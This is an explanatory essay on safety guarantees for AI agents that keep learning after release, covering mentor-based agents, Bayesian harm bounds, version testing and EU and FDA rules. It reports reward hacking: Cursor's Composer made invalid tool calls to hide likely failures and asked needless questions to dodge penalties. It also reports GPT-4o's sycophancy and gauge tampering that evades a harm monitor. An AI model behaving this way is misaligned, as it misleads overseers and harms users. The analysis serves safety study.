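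Ebtekar and Cohen's agent addresses this problem by treating new kinds of events as potentially disastrous. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior includes worlds where the reward can drop to −L forever. If the agent assigns probability p to such a drop, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 1,999, a probability of 0.1% lowers this bound to −1, at which point the agent hands control to a mentor. The agent also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn from the mentors.

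The prior covers every computable environment, so it always includes worlds where the first occurrence of a given event triggers the drop. Simple events get more weight in these worlds. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event, and let C be a constant that is the same for all events. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

the agent never causes the event until a mentor has caused it.

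L must therefore be about 1,000 times larger for an event that takes ten more bits to describe. A larger L can mean more work for the mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which a low value triggers a handover is at most L · ln(1/w)/(1 − γ), where w is the prior probability of the true environment and γ is the discount factor. With L = 1,999, w = 1% and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 920,000 steps.

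No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior is uncomputable. The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike, so it might never reach a useful flow rate that no mentor has achieved. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor that lacks the same restraint and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

### How often an agent must ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without a prior over environments. Let μ_t be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, if none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps is then the product

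μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T.

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

This is much stricter than requiring a low average risk. If an agent adds a risk of 1/√T at each of T steps, its average added risk approaches zero as T grows, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is only about 10^(−44).

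The agent never observes μ_t and learns only by asking the mentor what to do. To reuse an answer in another situation, it needs some connection between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that if the agent copies the mentor's action from an earlier situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

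Even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in the next. With L = 1, the risky action has an average risk of 0.0025%. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor always chooses the safe action.

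Guessing fails here because the mentor's policy can follow any pattern. The positive theorem assumes that the policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. One measure of learnability is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For the rules "open the valve if demand exceeds c", it is 1, because no such rule opens the valve at low demand and keeps it shut at high demand. If the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in a small region, both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero. The same holds for any sequence of situations if the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure based on how many mistakes an opponent can force a learner to make.

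At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It uses the mentor's past answers to predict what the mentor would do now.
2. It looks for the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If this situation is farther away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor and follows the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action.

It also asks at random times to improve its predictions. Learning limits the number of wrong predictions, and the threshold limits how much risk each one can add. With L = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.01, a wrong prediction adds at most 0.1% to the chance of catastrophe at that step. For longer runs, the agent uses a smaller threshold so that the total added risk still approaches zero.

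### When the agent's actions change what comes next

The 2024 theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. This can be misleading when actions have lasting effects. For example, an agent that opens the wrong valve and then acts perfectly in a flooded waterworks would incur no loss on any later step.

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues instead compare two runs from the same starting point, one controlled by the agent and one by the mentor. The agent's actions can have permanent effects, and nobody resets the environment. The main part of the proof limits how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's. Each step earns at most 1, so if the total chance of diverging from the mentor's path is R, the agent loses at most about TR in reward over T steps. The same rule for asking for help makes R approach zero, so the average loss per step does too.

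The rate depends heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Apart from constants and logarithms, both the average loss and the share of steps with a question shrink like

T^(−1/(2n + 2)).

Over a million steps, this factor is 3% for one feature but 53% for ten. With ten features, the factor would reach 1% only after 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues call these rates "only barely sublinear" and suggest that giving the agent recorded data before it starts could improve them.

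### What the mentor must provide

These guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the run, an agent with zero regret has the same chance. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues suggested that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it.

The mentor only needs to choose a safe action when asked, not recognise every dangerous one. This is a weaker requirement than in methods where a human overseer blocks bad actions, because a person may avoid an unfamiliar procedure without being able to tell that it is dangerous. But the mentor must answer before the agent acts, which may be impossible if a pressure wave arrives within a second. Liaw and Plaut also point out that supervising every system may become impractical as more come into use.

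Ebtekar and Cohen raise the further difficulty that each mentor inherits the results of others' actions. An engineer who has always run the pump safely may not know what to do after the controller puts it into a state she has never seen.

The agent must also detect when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues assume that it observes the whole situation and can measure distances between situations perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. If a pipe has cracked and no sensor shows it, today's readings may look the same as yesterday's, and the controller will reuse yesterday's answer without asking for help.

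### Bounding harm by the worst plausible theory

An agent without a mentor can still check each action against several theories of how the world works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start with a list of theories, each with a prior probability P(i). Bayes' rule updates these to posterior probabilities P(i | data) as observations arrive. One theory, i*, is true, but nobody knows which. For any δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every action:

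true chance of harm ≤ max over i of P(i | data) · P(harm | theory i) / (δ · P(i*)).

The proof shows that the evidence is unlikely ever to count heavily against the truth. Let W = 1/P(i* | data). For an observation z, let m(z) be the probability that the agent's mixture of theories gave it, and let p*(z) be its true probability. Bayes' rule multiplies W by m(z)/p*(z). The average of this factor over the true distribution is

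Σ p*(z) · m(z)/p*(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1,

where the sums cover every z that can occur, so W does not increase on average.

*Ville's inequality*, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole run, then implies that the probability of W ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ · P(i*). In that case, the true theory's term in the maximum is at least the true chance of harm, which proves the bound. The proof allows the agent's choices to influence the data, so it covers an agent that explores.

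The divisor makes the bound very loose. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, dividing by δ · P(i*) = 0.0005 multiplies the bound by 2,000. An action with a true harm probability of 0.1% gets a bound of 2 even when the true theory's posterior has reached 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. More data doesn't reduce the multiplier, because it depends on the prior. The bound can certify a limit of 1% only if the true theory predicts harm with a probability of at most 0.0005%.

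### A tighter bound and a test

Bengio and colleagues also give a tighter bound that does not use the multiplier. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and those ranked above it. If α is below δ · P(i*), the true theory stays in this set throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the true chance of harm is at most the highest chance that any theory in the set predicts.

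Suppose α is 0.0004 and three theories assess a pump setting:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.1% | Yes |
| B | 4.99% | 1% | Yes |
| C | 0.01% | 90% | No |

The tighter bound is 1%, while the first formula gives 190%. But if theory C had a posterior of 0.1%, it would stay in the set and raise the bound to 90%. A single unlikely theory can therefore block an action that is almost certainly harmless. In the two-valve emergency, each valve is fatal under one of two equally likely theories, so a guardrail based on this bound would block both, which is safe only if doing nothing is safe.

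Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated machine with ten possible actions. The agent knew ten yes-or-no features of each action but not which features raised the reward, so there were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at first. The agent had to seek high rewards, but the machine exploded if a reward exceeded a set limit. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes.

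The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so explosions and rewards were both low. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the predicted harm over all theories. The theorem guarantees nothing here unless α is below 1/1,024, and 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005, so only the most cautious settings have a useful guarantee.

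Even a guardrail that used the true theory failed to prevent many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because an episode with 25 actions at that risk has a 93% chance of an explosion.

### When no theory on the list is true

Both bounds require the true theory to have a prior above zero, and engineers who set α also need to know roughly how large that prior is. If every theory on the list leaves out the resonance at setting 47, even the most pessimistic one may imply that the setting is safe, and the guardrail would then allow it.

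Data may not reveal that the true theory is missing from the list. Bengio and colleagues give an example that works like a coin toss. Suppose the coin is fair, but the only theories on the list are that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. The posterior swings between the two theories forever. After 10,000 tosses, the odds favour one of these false theories by more than 100 billion to one in about half of all runs.

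In a follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose training an AI system to approximate the posterior and using its harm predictions as a guardrail. Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to let serious harm through. It assumes, among other things, that such predictors are rare and that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. But they measure safety against the posterior, not the real world, and acknowledge that a bad prior, too little data or a wrong class of models can make the posterior itself mistaken. Even a predictor that matched the posterior exactly could therefore approve setting 47.

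Another problem arises when the data contain only recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues (2024) compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the system records it. The two fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. If a gauge fails and misses a burst pipe, the evidence favours the second theory, under which an unrecorded burst is not harm. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to stay in the set until the first such failure. If the first theory also counts tampering with the gauge as harm, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the records would start to count against the first theory, which the guardrail needs.

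## AI systems that keep learning after release

The pump has one clear danger and a gauge that measures it. Companies also let *language models*, which are neural networks that write text, learn after release, and the dangers of these models are harder to list. A language model becomes an agent when software lets it run commands, edit files or send messages.

### Three ways to change after release

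A language model's behaviour can change in three ways after release. Its developer can update its *weights*, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The software around it can save notes, usually called memory, and show them to the model in later sessions. Within a single session, the model responds to its *context*, all the text it has received so far, including the user's corrections.

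| What changes | Who is affected | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everyone who uses that version | Until the next update | Restore an earlier version |
| Stored memory | Usually one user or organisation | Until someone deletes or edits the notes | Delete the notes |
| Context | One session | Until the session ends | Start a new session |

An agent can keep learning after its weights are frozen. Wang (2026), in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, points out that it can get better at its job without a new model, for example by learning to choose the right tool.

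For a safety guarantee, an agent's memory and context are part of the state, because they change the text the network responds to but not the network itself. Testers can in principle cover them by including long conversations and full sets of notes. But every user's notes are different, and a test with empty notes is weak evidence about an agent that has collected a year of them. New weights change the policy itself, so earlier tests were run on a different policy from the one people are using.

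### A new version every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates the weights of its coding model, Composer, unusually often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains Composer on users' reactions. Developers usually train such models in simulated programming environments, which reproduce the computer well, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate.

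One training cycle has four steps:

1. The current version serves users, and the editor records how they respond to its work.
2. Cursor's software turns billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these interactions into rewards.
3. A training program adjusts all the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its evaluation suites and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

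The cycle is short, about five hours, so that the data come from the version in training or a very recent one. With older data, training could more easily push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. With the retrained version of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. None of the three figures measures harm. For example, a user may keep an edit without noticing that it contains a security hole.

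### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded every training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

Discarding these examples also distorts any failure rate that engineers calculate from the remaining data. If a model fails 20 of 100 tasks and conceals half of those failures by making broken calls, the remaining data contain 10 failures in 90 tasks, a rate of 11% instead of 20%. The waterworks had a similar problem when it checked its pipes only some of the time, but here training gave the agent an incentive to influence which failures went unrecorded.

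The second failure arose because part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question scores 0. Asking then scores better on average than any edit with less than an even chance of success, even if the answer would not help. A quirk in Cursor's real reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Engineers noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward. The theorems on asking for help avoid this problem by requiring the share of steps with a question to shrink over time.

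Jackson and colleagues accept that *reward hacking*, earning reward in ways the designers did not intend, is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation. The model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data or calculates rewards. But they argue that cheating is also more likely to be caught in live training, because users trying to finish a job will object, whereas in a simulation the model would just get a higher score. Each attempt therefore "essentially becomes a bug report".

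This argument works well for failures that users notice quickly and dislike. It depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues state themselves. That condition did not hold in either failure. Cursor had discarded the examples with broken calls, so users' annoyance with those calls could not lower the reward. Engineers found the second problem because they were tracking the number of edits. Users can also report a bug only after encountering it, which is acceptable for an unnecessary question but not for a deleted database.

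### When users like the wrong thing

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets an agent learn from ordinary conversation with its users. The agent runs on the user's device and gets its answers from a model on a server. A second model rates each response as good, bad or neutral based on the user's next message. If that message contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the second model turns it into a short hint. The system then trains the agent to answer as it would have if it had been given the hint.

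They tested this with simulated users, played by another language model, who gave the agent school mathematics tasks. They counted training as complete when the agent's first response matched a user's preferences in three sessions in a row. With three users sharing one model, this took about 10 sessions on average, compared with about 15 for two systems that store memories without updating the weights. With a separate model for each user, all three methods took about 15 sessions, so this test doesn't show that updating weights is faster than storing memories for a single user.

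One simulated user was a student who had the agent do his homework and did not want it to look AI-written. The agent learned to leave out bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers. This was a success by the measure used in training, which reflected only what the user wanted, but the student's teacher would probably disagree. The system also has no step like Cursor's evaluation suites. Its four components host the agents' environments, judge responses, train the model and serve it, and none of them tests new weights before users receive them.

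Users can also approve of responses that harm them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Stored memory sometimes made the effect worse, though OpenAI has no evidence that it generally does.

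OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. It had no evaluation for sycophancy and relied on its automated evaluations, which generally looked good, and on a small A/B test in which users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over such problems even when the measurements look good.

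OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI updates its models much less often than Cursor does, so a slower schedule does not prevent this kind of failure.

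### Which premises hold

The theorems in earlier sections rest on assumptions that engineers can sometimes justify for a pump. Five of these assumptions matter most for a language model that learns from its users.

The premise of a safe starting policy comes closest to holding. A company can start from the version it already runs, just as the waterworks starts from settings that operators have used for years. But that version's record shows only that known failures are rare, and it covers only the tasks that people have brought so far. SafeOpt needs a starting point that is certain to be safe. The capped policies of Prinster and colleagues fit better because they need only a starting policy whose measured risk is acceptable, though they assume that the situations the agent meets keep coming from the same distribution.

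A few kinds of harm can be measured. Software can count failed tests, invalid tool calls and commands that touch forbidden files, so an adaptive rule could hold the long-run rate of such events near a target. Ratings and follow-up messages measure satisfaction instead, and with sycophancy they can improve as the harm gets worse. Ratings also miss harms that come to light months later or fall on people who never use the system.

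The assumption that the function class is regular mostly fails, because nobody has a limit for text comparable to the pump's slope limit. "Delete the old backups" and "delete the old backups after copying them" are nearly the same sentence, but an agent that confuses them may destroy a company's records. Even with a valid limit, learning would be slow when situations have many features. In Plaut and colleagues' theorem for actions with lasting effects, the shrinking factor for 1,000 features would still be 0.99 after a trillion steps.

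Drift comes from changes in users and from updates to the model. A company cannot bound how fast its users change. OpenAI noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and a new trick for misusing a model can spread in a day. The company does control its updates, however. If the users stay the same and an update makes no possible conversation more than c times as likely, the total probability of harmful conversations grows by a factor of at most c.

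Such a cap loosens with repeated updates because the factors multiply. With c = 1.01 and an update every five hours, the bound grows by a factor of about 4 in 30 days and more than 10 million in a year. Comparing every version with one fixed reference version would keep the bound at c but would also prevent the model from learning much. Limits on single tokens are even weaker. The training rule in OpenClaw-RL removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% in one update, but it does not forbid a larger rise. A 28% increase on each token makes a ten-token phrase about 12 times as likely.

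Backup policies exist, but they may not work when the agent needs them. A chatbot can decline to answer, and an agent can stop and ask a person. Both are usually safe at the start of a task, but less safe halfway through moving a customer's data or in a conversation with someone in crisis. As with Goodall's recoverable states, the backup has to work from whatever state the learned policy has left the system in.

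Restoring an earlier version is the most common backup, but it repairs only the model. It does not bring back deleted files, recall sent messages or undo decisions made on bad advice. The restored version will also read any notes the faulty version saved, unless someone removes them, and interactions from the faulty period can enter the next round of training.

### What a clean test shows

Because so many premises are missing, companies rely mainly on testing. Testing can bound a failure rate without a kernel, a norm or a model of the users, but it requires independent trials that resemble real use and someone who can recognise a failure.

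Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. If this is below 5%, a clean result would be surprising, so a tester who sees one can rule out that value of p at 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives

p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

To limit the failure rate to 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. If the tester planned to allow for one failure and one occurs, the same limit takes about 47,000 trials. Even this limit may not be strict enough. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 50,000 failures a week.

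The trials must be independent. Thirty thousand test requests made by rewording 100 originals may amount to little more than 100 trials, because a model that handles one wording correctly will often handle the others. Testers often use a second model to grade the responses, and if it misses half of all failures, the true bound is 6/n instead of 3/n. A test gives no bound on failures it doesn't score, however many trials it includes, and none of OpenAI's evaluations before the April update looked for sycophancy.

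### Testing a system that keeps changing

Each update creates a new system, so a certificate based on testing covers only one version. If a new version arrives every five hours and each needs 30,000 trials, the company must run 100 trials per minute. That is possible for short requests to a program. But if a typical task takes the agent an hour, the company needs 6,000 copies running for the whole five hours, and testing finishes just as the next version is ready.

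Adding up the trials of successive versions gives a bound on their average failure rate, but that bound may not hold for the newest version. Suppose 100 versions each pass 300 trials without a failure. The 30,000 clean trials show, at 95% confidence, that the average failure rate over the 100 versions is at most about 1 in 10,000. The newest version has had only 300 trials of its own, and a version that fails 1% of the time would pass all of them with a probability of about 5%.

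Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. A version with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing a 30,000-trial test. If a company keeps replacing rejected versions with new ones that are no better, the chance that at least one passes exceeds 50% after 14 tests.

The union bound gives a simple correction. One version every five hours makes about 1,750 versions a year. To keep the chance of passing any version above the limit during the year to 5%, the company can allow each test an error probability of 0.05/1,750. The number of clean trials needed per version then rises from about 30,000 to about 105,000, only about 3.5 times as many.

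Each test also needs new cases, because the proof assumes that nobody used the test cases to choose or train the version under test. If engineers retrain the model to remove the failures and then run the same cases again, a clean result shows only that the model now passes those cases.

Another problem arises when testers watch the results and stop as soon as they look good. Ville's inequality, which the previous section used for competing theories, makes this safe. To show that one version's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by about 1.00005 after each clean trial and halves it after each failure. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 or more, the score does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the score after every trial and stop when it reaches 20. This takes about 60,000 clean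 trials, plus about 14,000 more for each failure. The fixed test ends at the first failure, but it needs only half as many trials if there are no failures.

### What carries over from one version to the next

Limits enforced outside the network do not depend on its weights. If an agent has no password for the customer database, updating its weights does not give it one. Spending limits, backups the agent cannot reach, and a rule that a person must approve every payment also stay in place when the weights change. Engineers can verify these limits once and rely on them for many versions. They still have to look for ways around the limits, and a more capable version may find one that earlier versions missed.

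Test results carry over only if the company can show how much has changed. Suppose it runs the old and the new version on the same requests, with the same random numbers, and they respond differently to a share d of them. If the new version fails on a share r of those changed responses, then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d × r.

With d = 1%, the company can keep the increase to about 1 in 10,000 by showing that r is at most 1%. This takes about 300 trials without a failure among the changed responses. To find those responses, the company still has to run about 30,000 requests through both versions, but people or judging models need to grade only 300, which saves a lot of money if grading is the main expense. After 100 such updates, however, the failure rate could have risen by 1 percentage point without any single comparison showing a problem, so the company needs to run a full test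 from time to time.

The comparison also has to use the complete update. OpenAI tested its changes separately before combining them, and the combination behaved worse than any of the separate results had suggested.

Test requests only imitate real users, which is the weakness that led Cursor to train on real interactions. A company can make its trials more realistic by releasing each version to a small share of users first, but any failure in those trials affects a real person.

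### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for *high-risk* systems that keep learning. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the areas covered by the rules for stand-alone systems, including critical infrastructure, employment, education and law enforcement. These rules could cover a system that controls a city's water supply, but they don't cover a general coding assistant or chatbot unless its provider intends it for use in one of the listed areas.

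Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's text with the changes the EU adopted in July 2026. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs may influence the input for its later operations. Providers must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can bring it to a halt in a safe state, as far as appropriate and proportionate.

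Composer's broken tool calls formed a loop of roughly this kind, because the model's own outputs determined which examples reached the next round of training. It is less clear whether the Act's term "biased outputs" would cover this case. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15. The article sets no maximum failure rate. Providers must declare their system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

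The rule on updates matters more for a system that changes every few hours. A high-risk system needs a new *conformity assessment*, the procedure that shows it meets the Act's requirements, after any *substantial modification*. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The instructions for use must also list them.

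A provider can state in advance how often a system will retrain, on what data, and which tests each version must pass, but not everything that users will teach it. Article 43 does not specify how detailed the provider's description must be. Accepting any change produced by an approved procedure would allow almost unlimited drift, while requiring a description of each new behaviour would rule out most learning from users.

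These rules do not apply yet. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Providers will then also have to monitor their systems after release. The Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn.

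### What the US requires of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure, but only for medical devices. Manufacturers normally need new permission from the agency before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 lets them instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

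FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

- A description of the planned changes.
- A protocol for developing, testing and installing them, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The guidance covers both changes that people review one at a time and "continuous learning", where software installs changes automatically. It recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is, and that law lets the FDA set performance requirements for changes under a plan and require notification if the device does not work as intended. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the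 current version and keeps the three parts. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised its own document on such plans.

A change control plan comes close to an honest guarantee, because the manufacturer has to write down the tests and the limits before the device changes. The acceptance criteria determine whether the plan also limits the chance of harm. Requiring 30,000 trials without harm for every version would support a limit of 1 in 10,000, provided that the trials resemble use on real patients. If the plan requires only that average accuracy does not fall, a new version could do worse for a small group of patients if it did better for the rest.

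The procedure works best for a device with a narrow task, such as adjusting a ventilator, where engineers can say what a correct output is. It is harder to apply to language models. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and asked for comments on how to assess them before and after release. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. According to the law firm Katten, one difficulty raised in the FDA paper is continuous learning in devices already in use. Another is that a device may run on another company's general model, so the manufacturer must watch for changes in that model as well as its own.

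The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA therefore still has time to decide what evidence to ask for. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency has received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.
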